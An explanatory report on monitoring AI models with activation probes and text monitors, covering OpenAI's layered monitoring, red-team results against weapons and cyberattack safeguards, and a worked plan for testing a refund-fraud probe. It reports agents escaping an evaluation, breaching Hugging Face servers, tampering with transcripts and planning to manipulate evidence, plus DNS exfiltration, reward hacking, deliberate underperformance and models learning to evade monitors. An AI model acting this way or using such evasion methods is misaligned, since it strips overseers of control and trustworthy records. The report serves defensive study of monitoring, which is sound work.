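OpenAI later put probes in front of its text monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers of monitoring, followed by human responders. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes how they work:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's activations |
| Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
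| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code in isolation |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and similar records |

OpenAI adjusted the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting many false alarms. It is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes didn't flag. If the probes missed 20 incidents, the sample would contain one of them on average, with a 64% chance of containing at least one. If it contained one and the reviewer recognised it, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 20. OpenAI can therefore estimate a miss rate on live traffic, which it couldn't do from a flag rate or a count of alarms. If the probes flagged 10% of traffic, the sample would increase the share that the reviewer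 has to read to 14.5%.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI skips the probes for training runs of its most advanced models and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends both straight to the reviewer. The article attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they flag too much or catch too little. Either way, OpenAI relies on reading text for some of its most sensitive work and pays the extra cost.

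One reason may be that a text reviewer can send responders an explanation with its alarm. After a probe raises an alarm, another monitor or a person still has to read the transcript.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Diario TI reports that they coordinated through an improvised message board inside software for distributing code. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data. OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors during the evaluation, so even a perfect probe would have made no difference.

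Investigators therefore had to work out afterwards what had happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Inc. Russia quotes Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, as saying that there was too much data to make sense of without AI. The agents' written reasoning was valuable because it contained signs of deception and even plans to manipulate evidence. Zack Korman, who runs a company that develops monitoring systems, called such reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble and compared it to malware that announces itself.

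Text also helped explain the motive. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A probe for cyberattacks might have raised an alarm, but it couldn't have distinguished an agent trying to steal data from one trying to get a better test score. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

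However, transcripts can be incomplete or false. Goodfire reports that models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Tampering would also prevent anyone from recomputing the original activations later, since that requires the exact text. If a monitor had recorded its scores during the run, somewhere the models couldn't reach, it would have left evidence that didn't depend on the transcript.

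OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors switched on. Diario TI reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and has published no independent confirmation. It also expanded the monitors after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

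A case from September is better evidence that live monitoring can work, because nobody had staged it. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. If advanced training runs already skipped the probes then, as NDTV Profit says they do now, it was the text reviewer that detected the activity.

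Neither kind of monitor replaces ordinary computer security. According to Inc. Russia, Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed the year's incidents, would rather rely on detailed network logs than on AI monitors, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network closely enough. A log kept outside the sealed environment would record an unexpected connection regardless of what the model wrote or computed.

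## How well do the tools withstand deliberate manipulation?

An internal monitor, unlike an external network log, relies on values computed inside the model. A user's text, edits to the weights and further training can all change those values. How hard the monitor is to defeat depends on which of these methods an attacker can use and what they learn from failed attempts.

### Who might defeat a monitor

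A user who sees only the model's replies has the least information. If the provider records alarms silently and reviews them later, the user can't tell whether a monitor flagged an attempt or the model gave a poor answer.

A user who can tell when a monitor raises an alarm can do more to evade it. For example, Anthropic's weapons monitor stops a reply partway through, which prevents the harm but also shows the user that this version of the request failed, so they can try another.

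Someone who can read a model's weights, as anyone can with an open model, can test attempts to fool a monitor on private hardware, where no provider counts the failures. If they also have the monitor's weights, they can calculate its exact score for each attempt. Someone who alters a model on their own hardware does not need to fool a monitor, because they can leave it switched off. But a supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, could alter a model before delivery in a way that the buyer's tools miss.

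A monitor can also fail without an attacker. If training rewards a model for setting off fewer alarms, alarms may fall because the model misbehaves less, or because its activations have changed so that the monitor no longer detects the bad behaviour. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the second outcome circumvention. They avoid the more common term, obfuscation, because it suggests an intention to conceal, which the training algorithm does not have.

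### Recorded attacks and attackers who adapt

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks that people wrote earlier, often against a different system. About 1.4% of one such set got past Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 94% chance in 200. If the provider closed the account after five failures, the chance would be about 7%. Real attempts aren't independent, so these estimates would be too high for an attacker who keeps sending near copies of a failed request and too low for one who learns from each failure.

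A fixed set of attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. In their 2025 study of monitors that need less compute, Cunningham and colleagues used attacks from people who had been trying to break other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. The researchers warn that probes might compare less well with separate text classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked. A prompt that changes how the model processes a request may also change the probe's score, whereas a separate classifier processes the prompt with its own weights.

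On the other hand, if the activations no longer represent a request for a weapon, the model may not be able to answer it usefully. Only direct attacks on a probe can show which effect is stronger.

### Red-teaming the weapons safeguards

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of its weapons safeguards, the last of which was the cascade with a probe. The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers this detailed to all eight.

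| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One text classifier that reads whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

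Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. This is a good result for a system that costs so little to run, but it doesn't show that the probe made the safeguards harder to defeat.

The discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. It adjusts for the fact that some versions received far more attempts than others, but not for differences in how testers work. If one tester finds a vulnerability after 1,000 careful attempts and another finds the same one after 100,000 quick variations, their rates are 1 and 0.01, although the safeguard is equally weak. Attempts on the last version averaged about 114 an hour, so many were probably quick variations.

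The counts are also very small. If the version with the probe were exactly as secure as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were only as secure as the oldest version, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat discoveries as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

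The conditions changed between campaigns too. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking guides, which probably helped them attack more effectively. It also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered those for narrower attacks, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. The four versions didn't all guard the same Claude model, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

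The one successful attack on the version with the probe took 30 hours to develop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other version lasted as long before participants found its first vulnerability. This is partly because participants found only one vulnerability in the version with the probe. When they find 13, at least one is more likely to have been found quickly. The hours for the earlier versions are also the participants' own estimates.

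Attackers' skill matters at least as much as the hours they spend. In 569,000 attempts, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. Their success shows that a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. It doesn't show that the experts could defeat the later cascade, which has a probe. The paper also thanks FAR.AI and the British and American government AI testing institutes for attacking versions of the system, but it doesn't report their results separately.

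An attack that gets past a safeguard can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of the kind that defeated the oldest version of the safeguard. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, while guessing would give about 25%. The researchers worry about the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

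A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. During the tests, the team found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks.

### The disguised attacks on the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors on two sets of disguised requests. One used jailbreaks that were already public. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the other, which is called "adaptive red teaming". In both sets, the assumed attacker can only send prompts.

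| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | "Adaptive" attacks missed | Innocent security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Same probe design, different rule for combining token scores | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Mean linear probe | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but about twice as many "adaptive" attacks. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 431 adaptive attacks, of which the probe would have missed 183 and Flash 89, a difference too large to be due to chance. A team that tested only on known jailbreaks would have concluded that the probe was the more robust monitor.

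Part of the probe's disadvantage comes from the monitors' different thresholds, since Flash also flagged twice as many innocent security questions. In fairer comparisons, between monitors with similar false positive rates, the text monitors still did better on this set, but not by much. At a false positive rate of 6.71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of the "adaptive" attacks and the selected probe missed 42%. At roughly 13 to 14%, Flash missed 21% and the other version of the probe missed 23%.

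One probe had the best result on both attack sets, missing 0.8% of known jailbreaks and 3.9% of the "adaptive" attacks. But it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts and 70% of innocent security conversations, which is too many false alarms for the probe to be usable.

The test was less adaptive than its name suggests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each attack in one go and nobody refined the attacks against the probe. A separate check confirmed that the requests still led to harmful answers. The team first tried a more complicated method that gave the attacking model feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, but dropped it because it wasn't significantly better. The 42% figure therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't learn whether the probe raised an alarm. A patient person who did learn this might do better.

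Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could get past most existing guardrails. They present probes as a supplement to measures aimed at users. This makes sense because repeated attempts improve an attacker's chance of success, and a provider that notices a user's failed attempts can limit how many more the user gets.

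### Are internal monitors harder to fool than text monitors?

In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* claimed that activation monitors resist attack better than text classifiers at every level of access. The later results don't support this as a general rule. The selected Gemini probe did better than both text monitors on known jailbreaks but worse than both on the "adaptive" set. The mean linear probe, also an activation monitor, did worse than both text monitors on both sets. Performance varied more between probe designs than between a good probe and a good text monitor.

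Anthropic's red-teaming doesn't answer the question either, because the final system used a probe and a text classifier together. The results are better evidence for combining the two, though an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the text classifier. The probe's low threshold gives some protection. It sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the classifier, so an attack has to score lower than the top 5.5% of ordinary queries to get past the probe.

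### Training against a monitor

Research models have learned to evade both probes and text monitors when training penalised them for triggering alarms, as Wong, Engels and Nanda report in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Their experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

They found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. They simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time, and these suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Real monitors make errors that follow a pattern, which the model can learn to exploit during training. Random errors have no such pattern, so the model's best option is usually to do the task. With the 10% error rate, cheating on a coding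 task had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

Careful design helped. On two other tasks, some of the redesigned monitors reduced cheating to the level before training.

Goodfire reported more encouraging results in November 2026. Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The violation measures how far the model breaks a rule about its own internal concepts, and λ sets how much this counts relative to the task. Some rules concern expression, or what the model's outputs or activations contain. For a rule of this kind, such as one against cheating, the probe's score can serve as the violation. Other rules concern reliance, or what the model bases a decision on. For example, a model that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender, but changing the gender shouldn't change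 the score it gives the applicant.

The probe penalty had large effects on behaviour. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes maths puzzles that came with an answer file the models were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and the probe penalty reduced this to nearly zero. When the models moved on to chess problems, the one trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the one trained with it. Fel and colleagues also reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

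According to Booth, the tests used models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Fel expects the method to be easier to apply to larger models because they should represent concepts more cleanly, but nobody has yet shown this for a frontier model's training. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, and TIME discloses that its owner runs Salesforce, a Goodfire investor. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told TIME that the work could be a breakthrough. She said its practical use depends partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the right internal patterns.

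### Does the training wear out the probe?

The main worry is that the penalty makes the probe useless as a monitor. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers in an activation. Before training, this number averages 3 when the model cheats and 0 when it doesn't. After training, it stays at 0 in both cases. There are several possible reasons:

- The model has stopped cheating, which is what the developer wanted.
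- The second number now averages 3 when the model cheats. The old probe misses this, but a new linear probe trained on fresh examples would find it.
- The second number is now 3 in half the cheating cases, −3 in the other half, and 0 in honest ones. The averages are equal, so no linear probe works well. A detector that squares the number would get 9 for cheating and 0 for honesty.
- The layer no longer contains the information at all, so no probe on that layer can recover it.

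Fel and colleagues found changes of all these kinds. In most settings, a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept. How well the original probe kept working depended largely on how training used its score. An algorithm can use the score only as a reward, so the model learns to write responses that score lower. It can also adjust the weights directly to lower the score of a response the model has already written, which changes the activations without changing the text. In the cheating experiments, this direct adjustment badly damaged the original probe, even though cheating stayed rare. When the score served only as a reward, the original probe stayed largely reliable. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* likewise reports that a probe used as a reward to reduce invented facts still worked as a monitor afterwards.

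Wong and colleagues, however, found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift the model's activations away from what the probe could detect. The two teams used different tasks and training set-ups, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a probe will keep working just because its score is used only as a reward.

One precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, made before training began. The copy reads the responses that the changing model writes, and its activations can't drift. In tests on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues found that, at the same level of usefulness, this produced less harmful models than probes they kept updating. They also found that it left the trained model easier to monitor. However, running the second model uses up much of the compute that a probe would otherwise save during training.

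Refitting the probe also requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour from the newly trained model, which become scarce if the training worked. A customer would have no reason to ask for a refit unless the provider disclosed that it had trained against the probe.

### Manipulated explanations

Far less is known about whether someone can deliberately make an explainer give a false account. The published red-teaming covers alarms, and comparable attack success rates for lenses or natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are hard to find. The ordinary errors explainers make do suggest where they might be vulnerable.

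Anyone who can add text to a model's input can influence what an explainer returns. The J-lens probably returned "hiding" in the arithmetic case because the system prompt described tool calls as private. If a phrase can do this by accident, someone could presumably do it deliberately, either to make a harmless model look suspicious or to distract an analyst from a real problem. We don't know how often this would work.

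Whoever supplies the explainer has more control. An NLA's verbalizer is a language model with its own weights, and Fel and colleagues caution that reports from such a verbalizer may reflect its own knowledge instead of that of the model it is explaining. This can happen without any manipulation. A buyer who downloads a ready-made NLA therefore also has to trust the people who trained it. A good reconstruction score offers limited protection, since false explanations can score well too.

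Training a model against a probe could also disrupt explainers not used in the training. Wong and colleagues warn that shifted activations may break other interpretability tools without any obvious change in the model's responses. This could be hard to notice with an NLA, which would probably keep producing fluent paragraphs, whereas a broken probe may raise suspicion because its alarms stop.

Misleading text is easiest to expose when there is a second record to compare it with. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which a model listed ten correct answers in its written reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones. Anyone could see the mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the submission. An NLA's claim about an unspoken motive can't be checked against the transcript in this way. An analyst can compare the claim with sparse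 autoencoder features or a lens's output, which an attacker who controls only the NLA could not change. But all three tools rely on the same model's activations, so an attacker who can alter the model might make all three give misleading results at once.

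## How should an organisation test a tool before relying on it?

Published results can help a firm decide which tools to try, but they come from other models, users and attackers. A firm that hosts an open-weight model can run its own tests, and it has more need to than a firm that uses a model through the provider's service. In the model card for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI warns that some businesses will have to add safeguards to match the protection its own services provide.

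A hypothetical furniture retailer runs its customer-service agent on an open-weight model. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds. The retailer wants a probe to detect attempts to talk the agent into refunds that company policy forbids.

### What the alarm will do

The retailer should start by writing down what will happen after an alarm, because this determines how many errors it can tolerate. If each alarm sends a refund to an employee who can check 50 a day, the probe can flag at most 0.5% of conversations. If an alarm cancels the refund automatically, the retailer might accept no more than ten false alarms a day, which means a false positive rate of about 0.1%. It should also decide before the test how many fraud attempts the probe can miss and still be worth running, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever the test shows.

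### Harmless and harmful cases

The harmless cases should come from the retailer's own records, cover several months and include every language its customers use. Some should be difficult, such as angry customers with valid claims. The records may also contain fraud that nobody noticed, so an employee should read the supposedly harmless conversations that score highest before counting them as false alarms.

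Realistic harmful cases are harder to find. The retailer can use past frauds, but it only knows about those it caught. Employees who handle refunds can also play dishonest customers, and a language model can write variations. The retailer should also record whether each attempt would have worked without the probe, since missing an attempt that the agent would have refused anyway does little damage.

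The retailer then divides the cases into three sets, one each for training the probe, setting the threshold and running the final test. All conversations with one customer belong in the same set, as do all versions of one scam.

The set used to choose the threshold has to be large because a strict threshold depends on a few high scores. Suppose the retailer places the threshold just above the highest score among 1,000 harmless conversations. If it repeated this with many different samples, the real false positive rate would average about 0.1%, but it would exceed 0.3% for one sample in 20. The retailer would need a separate test set to find out whether its own sample was one of these.

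### What to report

The main result should be the miss rate at the false positive rate the retailer has chosen. Two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different miss rates at that setting. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of fraud attempts above every harmless conversation and ranks the other 10% randomly among the harmless conversations. Monitor B scores every fraud attempt above 95% of harmless conversations but below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A misses about 10% of the fraud attempts and B misses all of them.

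Both error rates also need a margin of uncertainty. If the probe misses 2 of 20 fraud attempts, the miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval from the Wilson formula runs from about 3% to 30%. With 20 misses out of 200, the miss rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 7% to 15%.

### How many harmless conversations are enough?

Suppose the probe raises no false alarms in n independent harmless conversations. If its real false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make the chance 5%:

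(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 conversations and no false alarms, the real rate could still be 1%, or about 100 honest customers a day. It takes about 3,000 conversations without a false alarm to support a rate under 0.1%. If false alarms do occur, the test needs more cases:

| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound | Conversations needed to support a rate under 0.1% |
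|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | About 10,500 |

Three thousand conversations is the minimum, and a good probe can easily fail a test of that size. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 conversations. The same probe would have a 57% chance of passing a test of 10,500 conversations that allows up to five false alarms. The retailer must choose the size of the test beforehand. If it keeps adding conversations until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

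### Why ten messages are not ten cases

Messages from the same customer aren't independent. The retailer could reach 3,000 cases quickly by counting ten messages from each of 300 customers instead of counting conversations. But a customer who writes in an unusual dialect does so in all ten messages, so the probe will probably flag several of them or none.

Statisticians estimate the effect with this formula:

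effective number of cases = number of messages / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of messages per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between messages in the same conversation. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 messages are equivalent to about 545 independent cases, so the upper bound on the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. If the correlation is 1, they are equivalent to only 300 cases, and the bound is 1%.

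A test that produces no false alarms can't show how correlated they are within a conversation, so it is simpler to count conversations rather than messages. The retailer can treat a conversation as flagged if the probe flags any message in it. This also matches what customers experience, because a customer who writes ten messages has ten chances of a false alarm. Harmful cases likewise need to be counted by distinct scam, because five hundred rewordings of ten scams show little about how the probe would handle an eleventh.

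### Comparison with a text monitor

A fair comparison gives the probe and the text monitor the same budget, including the engineers' time. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, the retailer's agent processes 20 million tokens a day. If a small text monitor cost €0.10 per million tokens, an invented but plausible price, it could read everything for €2 a day. The probe's saving in computation would hardly matter at this scale, so the probe would be worth using only if it caught fraud that the text monitor misses. For a service with a thousand times the traffic, the saving alone might justify the probe.

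To compare monitors fairly, the organisation should also give the text monitor the same labelled examples as the probe and spend time improving its prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their text monitors and found no significant improvement, which makes their comparison with probes more convincing.

The retailer should test both monitors on the same cases and at the same false positive rate. Suppose that, out of 200 fraud attempts, both catch 150, only the probe catches 18, only the text monitor catches 8, and neither catches 24. The probe catches 168 in total and the text monitor 158, but this is weak evidence that the probe is better, because two equally good monitors would split the 26 cases that only one caught at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. The result is better evidence for using both, since together they catch 176. The retailer would have to retest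 the combination, because using both monitors also combines their false alarms.

### Known changes and determined attackers

Next, the retailer should test the probe on foreseeable changes, such as longer conversations, pasted emails, new products and the weeks after a big sale. It must keep the threshold the same throughout and calculate a separate result for each group. If the 3,000 harmless conversations include only 60 in Dutch, and none sets off a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for Dutch speakers is still 5%. The retailer can also put typical scam phrases into harmless conversations to see whether the probe depends on surface cues.

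After that, the retailer should pay people to defeat the probe. They should know that the probe exists and, like a real customer, find out whether the refund arrived. The report should include their attempts, the hours they spent and the methods that worked. If the retailer then trains the probe on those methods, it needs to test the retrained probe with new attacks, preferably from different people.

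The attackers should be free to target the whole service. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, tested ChatGPT Agent and found two ordinary security flaws that at first seemed useless. Its experts then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. A test of the software or the AI protections alone might not have revealed it.

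### A silent run on live traffic

Before the probe can hold any refunds, the retailer should run it silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did with its cascade. It would process 280,000 conversations in four weeks. The live software may format prompts differently from the test software or store activations less precisely. Employees can check for such faults by sending known fraud attempts from ordinary accounts.

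A silent run is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring misses. Suppose the probe flags 560 conversations, 60 of which turn out to be fraud attempts. The retailer also reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that the probe passed and finds no fraud. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the passed conversations, about 840, could be fraudulent. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 93%.

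Reading conversations that scored just below the threshold and waiting for later evidence of fraud, such as a customer claiming the same refund from their bank, would be more useful. Even then, a silent run can't show how fraudsters will change their behaviour once the probe starts blocking them.

### When the model changes

A new model needs a new probe, which the retailer has to test from the start. Smaller changes, such as further training, compression to save memory, a new system prompt or access to a new tool, can also move the activations or alter what the agent does. After any of them, the retailer should run saved conversations through the old and new versions and examine every alarm that appeared or disappeared. It should then repeat the full test on recent conversations, because repeatedly adjusting the probe would gradually fit it to the saved ones.

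Further training can also make the model itself less safe. Ai2, a research institute that develops open models, describes how Goodfire traced a safety problem in one of them to individual examples used in later training. Changes outside the model matter too. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer includes new infrastructure, new application code and new threats among its reasons for repeating red-teaming. If the retailer must install an urgent update before retesting the probe, it can rely on a text monitor and employees in the meantime, provided it has tested that arrangement too.

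### Questions for a provider

A customer of a closed model can't run most of these tests on the provider's internal monitors, but it can ask for the results:

| Question | Answer that would be evidence | Answer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| What does the monitor look for? | A written definition with borderline examples | "Misuse" or "unsafe behaviour" |
| How much does it miss, and at what false positive rate? | Both rates, the number of independent cases and where they came from | An AUROC or a flag rate alone |
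| Who has tried to defeat it? | The attackers' access, feedback, hours, attempts and successes | A score on known jailbreaks |
| Did training penalise the model for setting off the monitor? | Yes or no, and if yes, a test on new cases from the trained model | A fall in the number of alarms |
| Which model version did you test? | Results for the version in use, and notice before it changes | Results for an earlier version |
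| When will you tell us about an alarm? | A deadline in the contract | A promise to report serious incidents |

Providers often answer such questions by describing their procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, reports that the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This information is useful to customers, but they can't calculate a miss rate from it.

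A blind test would provide the best evidence. With the provider's permission, the customer sends 50 harmful and 50 harmless conversations without revealing which are which, and the provider returns the monitor's verdicts without having to disclose any activations. If the monitor missed 5 of the 50 harmful conversations, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 4% to 21%. That range is wide, but the test would still expose a monitor that misses half of the harmful conversations the customer cares about.

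### Outside assessors

Independent specialists can examine things that a customer never sees, but only on terms the developer accepts. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Two of them will study questions close to the reliability of monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods for aligning and controlling them, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a broader test of the monitors but haven't settled its scope,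 according to the OpenAI description that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations rather than its monitors. Goodfire will use its own interpretability platform to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. None of the four descriptions specifically includes a test of the error rates of OpenAI's activation probes. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so a customer could learn little about its own service even from good results.

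Three of the four assessors also supply tools. Goodfire has the most direct interest, since it will use its own commercial platform in the assessment. OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a takeover at more than $5 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cites The Information. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. thezvi compares Goodfire's new role to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may still find real problems, but a buyer shouldn't treat its findings as an independent test of Goodfire's methods.

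Apollo Research offers Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, and might gain if customers distrusted developers' built-in monitoring. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing agents' behaviour, but is not being paid by OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

OpenAI also has considerable control over the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for the six weeks. OpenAI approves the assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

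Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same report that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave OpenAI with the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic. But Transluce also says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

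Earlier evaluations had similar restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers provided internal models and private information about their monitoring, then approved what METR could disclose.

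Outside evaluators can find weaknesses even with limited access. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during a summer pilot but had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A customer reading such a report should check which version the evaluators tested and whether anyone has confirmed the fixes.

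### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness would usually count as high-risk, but a furniture retailer's agent normally would not. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, so customers have a legal basis for asking some of the questions above.

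The article also requires resilience against errors and against outsiders who try to manipulate the system. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect attacks such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. An internal monitor could be one of those measures, but the article doesn't mention reading activations, and it doesn't set a maximum miss rate or false positive rate.

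The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that is closer to the retailer's procedure. It calls for realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and gives false positive and false negative rates as examples of what to measure. It also recommends that organisations document how far their results apply beyond the conditions in which the system was developed, and keep monitoring the system in use. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI adds red-teaming and cautions against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests.

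The framework treats explainability as one characteristic of a trustworthy system. But neither it nor the supplement calls for activation monitoring, so an organisation could follow both using only text monitors. If it chooses an internal monitor, the general demands for realistic testing apply to that too.
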